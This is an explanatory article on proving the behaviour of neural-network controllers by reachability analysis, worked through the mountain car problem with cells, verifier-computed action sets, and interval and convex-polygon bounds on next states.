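# Proving What a Neural-Network Controller Will Do: Reachability Analysis with Cells and Convex Polygons

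## The control loop, its reachable states and the mountain car

Reachability analysis is a family of methods for working out every state that a moving system can reach from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to prove that a vehicle will arrive where it should, or that it will never enter a dangerous state, without testing each starting state separately. Neural networks make compact and fast controllers. For example, the decision logic of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, fills a large table of scores, and researchers have explored compressing that table into a network. But the need for proof is pressing with such controllers, because nobody can tell from a network's thousands of weights what command it will give in a situation that no test covered. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer,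 2019) presents a way to get guarantees about these controllers and tries it on an underpowered car in a valley and on an aircraft that has to avoid another.

### States, commands and the closed loop

A state, written s, is a list of numbers that fixes everything about the system that matters for its next move. For a car on a track, position and velocity are enough. An action a is a command such as "push left". The dynamics are a function g that gives the state one time step later:

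s' = g(s, a)

The controller is a function f from states to actions, a = f(s). Substituting it into s' = g(s, a) gives s' = g(s, f(s)), which describes the closed loop, meaning the controller together with the system it steers. Without disturbances, the initial state determines the whole run. With a disturbance, such as an engine that delivers slightly more or less than commanded, one state has many possible successors, and a proof has to cover them all.

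Here f is a feedforward neural network, in which numbers pass through layers of simple units from input to output, without loops. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum z. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network uses max(0, z), so negative sums become zero and positive sums pass unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the network is an ordinary, though unwieldy, mathematical function.

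The last layer has no ReLU and gives one score for each available action. The controller issues the action with the highest score. If left, coast and right score −61, −75 and −58, the command is "right". The scores vary continuously with the state, but where two scores cross, a tiny change in position can flip the command from full left to full right.

### The mountain car

The mountain car goes back to Andrew Moore's doctoral thesis of 1990 and has long served as a test problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A car stands in a valley and has to get to the top of the right-hand hill with an engine too weak to climb it directly. Its state is a position p and a velocity v, and at each step

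p' = p + v

v' = v + 0.0015(u + δ) − 0.0025 cos(3p)

The command u is −1 (push left), 0 (coast) or 1 (push right). The disturbance δ is an error in the command, with magnitude at most w. Position p runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocity from −0.07 to 0.07, and the goal is p = 0.6. The equations come from *Verisig* by Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), where u could be any number between −1 and 1 and the model holds position and velocity within their limits. Julian and Kochenderfer reduced the commands to three and added the disturbance.

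If a car at rest at p = −0.5 pushes right with no disturbance, its velocity after one step is 0.0015 − 0.0025 × 0.071, or about 0.0013. Its position is still −0.5, because the new position depends on the old velocity.

The cosine term is the pull of gravity along the slope. It is zero at p ≈ −0.52, the bottom of the valley, and peaks at p = 0, half way up the right-hand hill, where it takes 0.0025 off the velocity at every step. The engine can add only 0.0015, so between roughly p = −0.31 and p = 0.31 gravity is stronger than the engine, and a car can cross that stretch only with speed it already has. A car that starts at rest at the bottom and always pushes right stops about half way up and rolls back.

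The solution is to back up the left hill first. The engine adds energy whenever it pushes in the direction the car is already moving. On the way back down, the car gains speed from both the descent and the engine, and it can enter the steep stretch fast enough to get over. If one swing is not enough, the car has to rock back and forth until it has enough energy. A good controller therefore drives away from the goal for part of many runs.

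Other versions of the problem have slightly different equations, goals and starting states, and a proof for one version does not carry over to another. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a standard software version, has the same engine power but updates the car's position using the new velocity instead of the old one, and puts the goal at 0.45. The foundation's *Mountain Car* has three commands, a weaker engine (0.001) and a goal at 0.5. In both, the car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer let it start at any position and velocity in the full range.

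Julian and Kochenderfer made their controller in two stages. The first was value iteration, a standard procedure for solving a decision problem whose dynamics are known. On a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities, they computed a Q-value for each state and action, which is the total reward to expect from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. Every step short of the goal earns −1, so a Q-value is minus the expected number of steps to the goal. The procedure sets all Q-values to zero, then repeatedly updates each one to the reward for the current step plus the best Q-value available from where the car lands next, until the values converge. It interpolates when the car lands between grid points. Julian and Kochenderfer gave δ the values −0.5, 0 and 0.5 with equal probability so that the resulting commands would tolerate a noisy engine.

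In the second stage they trained a network to reproduce the table. It has two inputs, five hidden layers of 30 ReLU units and three outputs, for a total of 3,903 weights and biases. They put the heaviest penalties on errors that could change the command, which were scoring the best action too low or the others too high. The finished network, which hardly ever coasts, chose the same action as the table in 97.80% of cases, and its scores were off by 5.69 on average. That is a good match by the usual standards of training, but in about one state in 45 the network gives a different command from the one value iteration found best. A proof about the table would not cover those states, so the proof has to be about the network.

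### Reachable sets and over-approximations

The reachable set R(t) contains every state the closed loop can be in after t steps from a given set of starting states, R(0). R(t+1) contains every state the closed loop can reach in one step from a state in R(t) under some allowed disturbance. Computing with whole sets covers infinitely many starting states at once, which separate runs cannot do.

The reachable states can rarely be computed exactly. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls exact computation intractable in general for nonlinear dynamics with a neural network in the loop. The mountain car illustrates why. The cosine bends the straight edges of a set into curves, and the set splits wherever the network's command changes, with the pieces moving in different directions. The next step then bends and splits those pieces again.

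Practical methods instead compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the true set and may contain more. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) shows in a short lemma why this is enough to prove safety. If the over-approximation contains no dangerous state, neither does the true set. Likewise, if the over-approximation lies wholly within the goal, so does the true set. But an over-approximation that overlaps the danger zone doesn't prove the system unsafe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states the system never visits.

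A method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model analysed. A sound method may still fail to prove true things, and often does when it uses over-approximations. The guarantee applies only to the model, so if a real car's engine gives less than 0.0015 per step, a proof that assumes 0.0015 does not cover that car unless the shortfall fits within the disturbance the proof allowed for.

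### Arriving, avoiding and the limits of testing

Goal reaching requires that something good happens: every start leads to a goal state. Avoidance requires that something bad never happens, so that no run enters a dangerous state at any step. A reach-avoid property asks for both. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define them over a limited number of steps T, for a goal set G and a set A of dangerous states. In words and the notation used above:

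- Goal reaching: for every start there is a time t ≤ T at which the system is certain to be in G.
- Avoidance: for every time t ≤ T, R(t) and A have no state in common.

The definition of goal reaching allows trajectories from different starting states to reach the goal at different times. The mountain car is a pure goal-reaching problem, since no position on the track is dangerous. In aircraft collision avoidance, the model gives the aircraft no destination, and the controller must only avoid a near miss, defined as less than 100 feet of vertical separation and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation. Ivanov and colleagues also verified a reach-avoid problem, in which a small drone had to reach its goal without hitting obstacles. Satisfying one property does not guarantee the other. For example, a car parked at the bottom of the valley avoids every crash but does not reach the goal.

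A single failed run disproves either property, but successful runs are much weaker evidence, because both properties must hold from every start. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, tested the mountain car controller of Ivanov and colleagues, which had been proved to earn a reward above 90 from every start at rest between −0.59 and −0.4. They gave the car a small random initial velocity, and in 50 million simulations it missed the reward target at a rate of 1.6 in 100,000. At that rate, 10,000 random runs would all succeed about 85% of the time, so a tester would most likely see no failures. The failures in the study don't contradict the proof, which covered only cars starting at rest.

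If 10,000 simulated runs all succeed, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 runs fail when the starts and disturbances come from the same random source. Random disturbances will also almost never produce the worst-case run that a guarantee has to cover. If each error is equally likely to help or hinder the engine, the chance that 50 in a row all hinder it is about one in 10^15.

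Average rewards can also hide failures from particular starting positions. By the usual benchmark rule, a controller has "solved" the mountain car if its mean reward over 100 trials is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues proved a reward of at least 90 for each start separately, except for those between −0.6 and −0.59. When they looked in that range, they found that the car earned only 88 from p = −0.6. They suspected that few training runs had begun there. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) notes that industry relies widely on sampling because it scales, though it gives no formal guarantee. It also describes proofs that use a mathematical certificate such as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that decreases along every run, but such certificates are often hard to construct.

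Checking the network by itself also doesn't prove that the car will reach the goal. A verifier is a program that proves bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. It covers infinitely many states, but only one command from each. Suppose it proves that the network always pushes left when the car is nearly at rest near the bottom of the valley. That push may start a successful swing, or it may belong to a cycle in which the car rocks forever without gaining height. The outcome depends on the later commands and the dynamics between them, and after a few steps the car has left the region that the bound covers.

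### Where the method came from and how it runs

Xiang and Johnson had already divided a network's inputs into boxes, bounded the output over each box, and alternated between bounding the network and bounding the system's motion. Julian and Kochenderfer present their separate treatment of network and dynamics as a departure from many earlier approaches. Compared with Xiang and Johnson, their contribution is narrower: they let any existing verifier supply the bounds, allow discrete commands, and show how much error in the dynamics a guarantee can tolerate. Whether separate or joint analysis is better is still an open question. Akinwande and colleagues say that separate analysis copes better with large networks, but their own 2026 method analyzes the two jointly to track how state and command depend on each other from step to step.

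The 2019 method runs as follows:

1. Divide the state space into small boxes, the cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find its action set, that is, all commands the network might give somewhere in the cell.
3. For each cell and each action in its set, compute a next-state region, a box or convex polygon that contains every state the system can be in one step later.
4. Record every cell that this region touches as a possible successor.
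5. Begin with the cells that contain the starts, replace them by all their successors, and repeat for as many steps as needed.
6. Compare the result with the property. If at some step only goal cells remain, every start reaches the goal. If no dangerous cell ever appears, the system is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers.

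## Cells and the actions a network can take in them

The first two steps of the method replace the network with a table of cells and their action sets. The rest of the analysis uses only the table, so a missing entry can make the final proof invalid.

### Cells and action sets

In the mountain car problem, a cell is a rectangle of states, with position between p_min and p_max and velocity between v_min and v_max. In a system with more state variables, a cell is a box with one range per variable. The cells cover the whole state space and overlap only along their edges. Julian and Kochenderfer used 341,523 cells for the mountain car, some much smaller than others.

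The action set of a cell S, written A_S, has to contain f(s) for every state s in S, and it may contain more. The method then makes its key relaxation: it treats every action in A_S as possible from every state in S. It replaces the true set of next states

{ g(s, f(s)) : s in S }

with

{ g(s, a) : s in S, a in A_S }

The second set is an over-approximation of the first, because A_S includes every f(s).

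The relaxation adds states when a decision boundary crosses the cell. Suppose a small cell at the bottom of the valley, where gravity is close to zero, covers velocities from −0.001 to 0.001, and the network pushes left if the car is moving left and right otherwise. Ignoring gravity and disturbances, the cars pushed left end up with velocities between −0.0025 and −0.0015, and the cars pushed right end up between 0.0015 and 0.0025. The action set is {left, right}, so the relaxation also allows a car moving right at 0.001 to be pushed left, which leaves it at −0.0005. The two ranges grow to −0.0025 to −0.0005 and 0.0005 to 0.0025, twice their true width.

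All the added velocities come from pushes against the car's motion, which drain its energy. The real network never outputs such a push in the cell. If the analysis allows these pushes at every swing, it may find a run in which the car never builds up speed, although no such run exists.

With this relaxation, the verifier has to examine each cell only once, however many steps the analysis covers. The proof also holds for any other controller whose command in each cell comes from that cell's action set. In a cell with only one action, the relaxation adds no behavior beyond the network's own.

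### Asking a verifier whether an action occurs

Finding an action set comes down to one question per action: is there a state in the cell where this action scores highest? To prove that there is none, the analyst takes the desired property ("the network never pushes left in this cell"), negates it, and has the verifier search for a state that satisfies the negation. For "left", the verifier looks for a p and a v with

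p_min ≤ p ≤ p_max and v_min ≤ v ≤ v_max

left score ≥ coast score and left score ≥ right score

If it finds such a state, "left" joins the action set. If it returns "unsatisfiable", usually shortened to UNSAT, no such state exists and "left" stays out. With three actions per cell, the mountain car needs a little over a million queries. (Julian and Kochenderfer write that the target score must be "less than" the others. That would suit a network whose lowest score wins, but their controller picks the highest.)

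A verifier can also run out of time before determining whether the network can give an action. The analyst should then add the action to the set, because an extra action can make a proof fail but cannot make it false. Leaving out an action the network does give is far worse, because the analysis then ignores real runs and may "prove" something untrue.

### ReluVal: keeping formulas instead of numbers

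*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents ReluVal, a verifier that bounds a network's output by passing ranges through it layer by layer. Its example is a tiny network for steering an aircraft. The inputs are x, between 4 and 6, and y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden units compute ReLU(2x + 3y) and ReLU(x + y), and the output is the first minus the second. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 20.

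Plain interval arithmetic puts the first unit between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11. The output then lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22, which is too wide for a proof. But an output of 22 is impossible, because the first unit equals 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, and the second equals 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two units separately, even though they have the same inputs.

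ReluVal carries formulas forward instead. Both sums are always positive here, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. This lies between 6 and 16, which is the exact range.

Splitting the input range also tightens the bounds. If plain interval arithmetic treats y from 1 to 3 and y from 3 to 5 separately, it gets 2 to 16 and 6 to 20, and the upper limit of 20 is just low enough for the proof. ReluVal combines formulas with splitting. When its bounds are too loose, it halves the input range with the greatest estimated influence on the output and tries again on each half. It also tests sample points, which may turn out to be counterexamples. Wang and colleagues proved that enough splits bring the bounds as close to the true range as desired. The splits are used only within a query and don't change the cells of the reachability analysis.

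The formulas stop working at a unit whose sum can be either negative or positive. With the same inputs, x − y runs from −1 to 5, and no single linear formula describes ReLU(x − y) over that range. ReluVal then keeps only the bounds 0 and 5 and drops the connection to x and y. Suppose the output is x − ReLU(x − y), which equals the smaller of x and y. Its true range is 1 to 5, but ReluVal's bounds before any splitting would be −1 and 6.

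A verifier can determine which actions are possible in a cell by bounding the differences between the network's action scores. If the score for pushing right minus the score for pushing left stays above zero throughout the cell, the network never pushes left there.

### Reluplex and linear regions

Reluplex, the other verifier in the 2019 study, treats the query as a system of equations and inequalities. If these are all linear, the simplex method can find a solution or show that none exists. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero but not across it, so each unit has two cases. Once every unit is assigned a case, the whole network is linear and simplex can answer the query.

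The mountain car network has 150 ReLUs, which gives 2^150 combinations of cases, far too many to try. Reluplex therefore splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the search cannot proceed otherwise, and it returns UNSAT when every branch has failed. In exact arithmetic, its answers would be exact and there would be no bounds to tighten.

The combinations of cases divide the input space into linear regions, and every score is a linear function of the state within each region. The network's weights determine these regions, which are irregular polygons in the mountain car's two dimensions, whereas the analyst chooses the cells. A cell can overlap many linear regions, and a large linear region can contain many cells. The command can change within a linear region, because two linear scores can cross there. If a cell lies inside a single linear region, ReluVal's formulas are exact on that cell,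 which is one reason small cells are easier to check.

### alpha-beta-CROWN

Verifiers have improved a good deal since 2019. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that alpha-beta-CROWN came first among thirteen tools. In the main part of the competition, it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others.

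The main advance of alpha-beta-CROWN over ReluVal is how it handles ReLUs whose input can be negative or positive. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes how the program encloses such a ReLU between two straight lines, which preserves the connection to the network's inputs. If the ReLU's input z ranges from −1 to 5, then ReLU(z) lies on or below the line (5/6)(z + 1) and on or above the line αz, for any α between 0 and 1. The program tunes α to get the tightest result.

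In the example x − ReLU(x − y), the upper line gives a lower bound of

x − (5/6)(x − y + 1) = (x + 5y − 5)/6

which is at least 0.67. The lower line with α = 1 gives an upper bound of x − (x − y) = y, which is at most 5. The output therefore lies between 0.67 and 5. That is close to the true range of 1 to 5 and much better than −1 to 6. In a deep network, the program starts from the output and works backward, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines until only the inputs remain.

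To answer a query, the program first looks for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points. If it finds none, it bounds the whole box once. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the box repeatedly and bounds the pieces on a graphics processor, tens of thousands at a time. The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

The program also accepts conditions joined by "or", which are needed to compute action sets. To prove that the network never pushes left in a cell, it is enough to show that at every state either "coast" or "right" outscores "left". A piece of the cell passes once the program can show that one of these two actions outscores "left" throughout the piece. The proof can therefore use "coast" in one part of the cell and "right" in another.

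### One missing action and three spurious ones

Julian and Kochenderfer computed the mountain car's action sets with ReluVal, with Reluplex, and by running the network on 100 random states in each cell.

| Method | Cell-action pairs found | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 344,126 | one action missed |
| ReluVal | 344,127 | none |
| Reluplex | 344,130 | three spurious actions |

Every cell has at least one action, so only 2,604 of the cell-action pairs in ReluVal's total are second or third actions. At least 99.2% of the cells therefore have a single action, and the relaxation adds nothing in them. Decision boundaries are thin compared with the regions between them, so few cells cross a boundary when the cells are small.

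Sampling came very close, but about 34 million sampled states missed one action that the network does give somewhere, and missing an action is the dangerous kind of error. If an action takes up 1% of a cell, 100 random states miss it 37% of the time. More samples make that less likely, but they can still miss an action that takes up a smaller part of the cell.

Reluplex's three errors are harmless by comparison because they can only make the analysis more conservative. The solver accepted states slightly outside the cell because it allows constraints a small tolerance. Julian and Kochenderfer found that reducing the tolerance removed the spurious actions.

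The same problem affected the verification competition. In earlier years the organizers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a search with no solution under the original constraints may have one under the loosened ones. One tool could therefore prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample has had to satisfy the input constraints exactly.

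### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Tolerances are needed because floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits. A verifier's rounding errors can push a bound past the true value and make a proof unsound. ReluVal guards against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Wang and colleagues report that rounding made some of Reluplex's counterexamples false.

Outward rounding makes the bounds valid for the network in exact arithmetic. But the computer in the car or aircraft rounds too, and its results depend on the precision of its numbers and the order in which it adds them. Computed from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 with 32-bit numbers and 1 with 64-bit numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that valid bounds on the exact network may not contain the deployed network's output. They also built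 networks whose behavior changes with the precision or the order of additions, and every verifier they tested was wrong about some of them. Rounding can change a network's properties even without an attacker. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does with 32-bit numbers.

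Rounding is much less dangerous for a small controller that nobody has tampered with, because it can change the command only where two scores are almost equal. The mountain car's scores are often around −60, where neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000004 apart. An analyst could add an action to the set whenever its score comes within a small margin of the best. If the margin exceeds the total rounding error on the hardware in use, the action sets also cover the deployed network. The extra actions would appear only in cells very close to a decision boundary.

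Programming errors may be the bigger practical worry. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Agate, an early and unfinished tool, gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT gave 94 and alpha-beta-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, a tool written largely by AI, gave none and came second overall.

Such counts may be too low, because the organizers usually don't know the right answer and notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set of problems with hidden counterexamples that the alpha-beta-CROWN team contributed for this reason. A tool that answers UNSAT to any of them probably has a bug.

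One wrong UNSAT among a million queries could invalidate a reachability proof. It is reassuring that ReluVal and Reluplex, which work in very different ways, gave different results for only three actions, and that the tolerance explains all three. Having verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check would be a stronger safeguard, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

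### Continuous commands and noisy sensors

Some controllers output a number, such as a steering angle, instead of choosing from a list. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) handle these controllers by using the verifier to find the smallest and largest output in each cell, and the action set is the interval between them. For a single output, the network gives every command in the exact interval somewhere in the cell, because a ReLU network is continuous. With several outputs, the action set is a box or another polytope (a shape with flat sides), which may include combinations of commands that the network never gives. In either case, the relaxation still pairs every command in the set with every state in the cell.

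If the sensors can be off by up to e, the network may receive a position up to e outside the cell that contains the car. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) therefore enlarges each cell before computing its action set. For a cell with positions from −0.50 to −0.49 and a sensor error of 0.005, the query would cover −0.505 to −0.485. The next-state region still starts from the original cell, because the error changes only the measured position. With the enlarged queries, more cells reach across a decision boundary and get a second action, possibly the opposite of the first.

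### Controllers that see through a camera

Dividing the space of possible images into cells is infeasible, even when the images are small. The controller that Katz and colleagues studied steers a taxiing aircraft using images of 8 by 16 pixels. Dividing the brightness of each of the 128 pixels into just two ranges would give 2^128 cells, and almost all of them would contain images that look nothing like a runway.

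Katz and colleagues trained a second network, the generator, to produce the image that belongs to a state. The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the center line and its heading error. The generator takes these two numbers and two latent variables, which represent everything else that changes the image, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. They trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make images that another cannot distinguish from real ones. They then trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate the generator, since most verifiers cannot handle the original architecture.

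Joining the generator to the controller gives one network that takes four inputs and outputs a steering command. The analyst can divide the two-dimensional state space into cells as before. Each query covers a cell and the full range of both latent variables, so the action set includes the command for every image the generator can produce in that cell. Katz and colleagues used this method to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves toward the center.

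The proof covers only images that the generator can make. To judge how much that leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. This is a useful check on the generator, but it doesn't cover conditions missing from the training images, such as snow on a runway photographed only in summer.

The latent variables also cause a problem. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that they exist to make a GAN's images diverse, whereas verification needs narrow sets of realistic images. The paper therefore uses a model that produces exactly one image per state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that such a model has no variation to check. Their own image model has latent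 variables that stand for physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof applies to a definite range of conditions. Their analysis lets these conditions change freely between steps, which adds impossible runs, much as the relaxation of actions does.

Akinwande and colleagues tested their methods on a car that has to brake in an emergency. With an existing GAN, their verification procedure settled the whole state space, either proving each cell safe or finding a failure in it. The best earlier verifier had left 38% of the space unsettled. With their own image model, they settled over 80% of the state space in a version with color images, for which nobody had published results before.

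### Controllers that are constant on each cell

A controller can also be designed to give only one command in each cell. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, do this with existing networks by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the network. All states that round to the same grid point then get the same command, so running the network once per cell replaces the verifier's search. This works for networks of any size or design. But the proof applies only to the controller with rounding, so the aircraft has to round its inputs too.

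In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) train controllers with the rounding built in. Each controller compares every input with 63 fixed thresholds and records only which thresholds the input reaches. Two layers of small lookup tables process the resulting bits, and the number of ones in the final layer's output determines the command. The command can change only when an input crosses a threshold, so it is constant on each box between thresholds. On four of five simulated robot tasks these controllers did about as well as ordinary networks, but on the fifth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, they scored 7,500, compared with 11,500 for an ordinary network.

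In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use lookup-table controllers in reachability analysis. Whenever a set of next states crosses a threshold, they split it there, so that each piece has exactly one command. The relaxation then adds no conservatism, and any that remains comes from bounding the motion. The lookup tables also use no floating-point multiplication, which removes most of the rounding problem.

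The number of boxes still grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 63 thresholds per input, a controller with two inputs has at most 4,096 boxes, but one with ten inputs can have more than 10^18. The analysis therefore has to limit its command lookups to the boxes the system can reach.

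## Bounding the next state with intervals and convex polygons

Once the action sets are known, the third step computes a next-state region for each cell and each action in its set. This calculation uses only the dynamics and the cell's edges, not the network.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d, then

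x + y lies between a + c and b + d

x − y lies between a − d and b − c

If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then x − y lies in [a − d, b − c], because the smallest difference is the smallest x minus the largest y, and the largest difference is the largest x minus the smallest y. The product xy lies between the smallest and the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

Each of these operations gives the exact range on its own, but the computed range can be too wide when a calculation uses the same uncertain quantity twice. Rump gives an example in a survey of methods for rigorous computation. Suppose we know only that π lies between 3.14 and 3.15 and e between 2.71 and 2.72. Then π − e lies between 0.42 and 0.44. Adding e back should return the range for π, but it gives 3.13 to 3.16, which is three times as wide. This happens because widths add under subtraction as well as addition, so uncertainty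 never cancels. Even the range computed for x − x is twice as wide as the range for x, although x − x is always zero.

This is the dependency problem, which also made the plain interval bounds on ReluVal's small aircraft network too loose. If a continuous formula contains each uncertain quantity only once, the problem cannot arise, and interval arithmetic gives the exact range.

### Bounds on position and velocity

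The mountain car's equations are

p' = p + v

v' = v + 0.0015(u + δ) − 0.0025 cos(3p)

Only the cosine takes some work to bound. Let c_min and c_max be the smallest and largest values of cos(3p) in the cell. They occur at the cell's left and right edges unless the cosine has a peak or trough in between. On this track it has only one peak, of 1 at p = 0, and one trough, of −1 at p = −π/3 (about −1.047). In a cell with positions from −0.01 to 0.02, for example, the cosine is 0.99955 at one edge and 0.99820 at the other, but c_max is 1. A program that checked only the edges would put the lowest next velocity too high by about 0.000001, a small error that would still make the bound false.

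Julian and Kochenderfer obtain four bounds, where w is again the largest disturbance:

p' ≥ p_min + v_min

p' ≤ p_max + v_max

v' ≥ v_min − 0.0025 c_max + 0.0015(u − w)

v' ≤ v_max − 0.0025 c_min + 0.0015(u + w)

The lower bound uses the largest cosine because gravity reduces the velocity most when the cosine is largest. The four bounds together describe a box, and each is exact because no formula contains p, v or δ more than once.

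A program should round all of these bounds outward, which is easy to get wrong. In the lower bound on v', it has to round the final sum down but the product 0.0025 c_max up, because it subtracts that product. Rump warns of the same mistake in a matrix calculation. The number 0.0025 also has no exact binary form, so a strict program would treat it as a very narrow interval.

### A combination in which the velocity cancels

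The box treats p' and v' as unrelated, but both of them contain v. Subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

v' − p' = −p − 0.0025 cos(3p) + 0.0015(u + δ)

This gives two more bounds:

v' − p' ≥ −p_max − 0.0025 c_max + 0.0015(u − w)

v' − p' ≤ −p_min − 0.0025 c_min + 0.0015(u + w)

The analyst has to subtract the formula for p' from the formula for v' before bounding the result. Subtracting the range for p' from the range for v' would bring back the dependency problem and give a bound that the box already implies.

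Each of the six inequalities holds on one side of a straight line, a region called a half-plane. The points that satisfy all six form a convex polygon, which means that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

### One cell worked out

Take the cell with positions from −0.50 to −0.49 and velocities from 0.020 to 0.025. The car is near the bottom of the valley and moving right. The command is "right" (u = 1) and there is no disturbance. Here 3p runs from −1.5 to −1.47, so c_min is 0.07074 and c_max is 0.10063. The bounds are as follows:

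| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| p' | −0.480 | −0.465 |
| v' | 0.02125 | 0.02632 |
| v' − p' | 0.49125 | 0.50132 |

Within the box alone, v' − p' could be anything from 0.48625 to 0.50632, which is twice as wide a range.

The box has an area of 0.015 × 0.00507, or about 7.61 × 10^−5. The two slanted lines cut off its upper left and lower right corners. Each corner is a right triangle with legs of 0.005 and an area of 1.25 × 10^−5, so the polygon's area is 5.11 × 10^−5.

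To see how good that is, compare it with the area of the true image, the set of states the car can really reach from the cell. The Jacobian determinant gives the factor by which one step enlarges a tiny patch around a state. A small change in p changes p' by the same amount and v' by 0.0075 sin(3p) times as much, while a small change in v carries over fully to both. The determinant is therefore

1 × 1 − 1 × 0.0075 sin(3p) = 1 − 0.0075 sin(3p)

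In this cell, sin(3p) is close to −1, so the step enlarges areas by about 0.75%. The cell has an area of 5 × 10^−5 and its image 5.04 × 10^−5. The box is about 51% larger than the image, while the polygon is only 1.5% larger.

### Why a box fits badly

If we ignore the engine and gravity, every car keeps its velocity and moves right by that velocity, so the cars at the top of the cell move 0.025 and those at the bottom move 0.020. This shears the rectangle into a parallelogram that leans to the right. The area stays the same, but an upright box around the parallelogram has to be 0.015 wide instead of 0.010.

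The two corners that the box adds contain states the car cannot reach. A car in the upper left corner would be far to the left and moving fast. But only a car that started slow ends up that far left, and a single push cannot make it fast.

If a cell has width P in position and V in velocity, the box exceeds the true image by a fraction of about V/P, which is one half in the worked cell. Shrinking the cell without changing its shape reduces the absolute excess but not this fraction. The polygon's excess is about 0.0075 P/V near the bottom of the valley. Gravity causes this excess by slightly tilting the top and bottom of the parallelogram, and it would become noticeable only in cells that are very long in position and very narrow in velocity.

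### Corners and the overlap test

The polygon has six corners. Two are corners of the box, and the other four are the points where the slanted lines cross its sides. The line v' − p' = 0.50132 crosses the left side, p' = −0.480, at v' = 0.02132 and the top, v' = 0.02632, at p' = −0.475. The line v' − p' = 0.49125 crosses the bottom and the right side.

| p' | v' | Starting state that leads there |
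|---|---|---|
| −0.480 | 0.02125 | none |
| −0.480 | 0.02132 | p = −0.50, v = 0.020 |
| −0.475 | 0.02632 | p = −0.50, v = 0.025 |
| −0.465 | 0.02632 | none |
| −0.465 | 0.02625 | p = −0.49, v = 0.025 |
| −0.470 | 0.02125 | p = −0.49, v = 0.020 |

Four of the six corners are images of the cell's corners. The other two are the tips of thin slivers along the bottom and top, and these slivers make up the remaining 1.5%.

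The corners are useful for drawing the polygon, but they aren't needed to find which cells it touches, which is all the method requires. In a cell with positions p from a to b and velocities v from c to d, the difference v − p runs from c − b to d − a. The polygon and the cell overlap exactly when their ranges overlap for all three of position, velocity and the difference. This works because two convex polygons that do not meet can always be separated by a line parallel to a side of one of them, and here the sides have only three directions.

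For example, the cell with positions from −0.480 to −0.478 and velocities from 0.025 to 0.026 lies entirely inside the box, so the box would make it a successor. The polygon excludes it because the smallest value of v − p in the cell is 0.025 + 0.478 = 0.503, which is more than the polygon's limit of 0.50132.

With three or more state variables, comparing ranges in the directions of the faces can miss a gap between two shapes. The test then reports a false overlap, which adds an unnecessary successor but leaves the method sound. Ranges that only touch should also count as overlapping, because rounding may have hidden a real overlap.

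Next-state regions can also extend past the edge of the state space, for instance when a fast car gains speed. Cutting off the part outside would lose real states. If the model holds the car at its limits, the analysis has to move the states outside back to the edge and record the cells there.

### When the slanted bounds are exact

The formula for v' − p' contains p twice, once on its own and once in the cosine. Julian and Kochenderfer bound the two terms separately, so the dependency problem could return.

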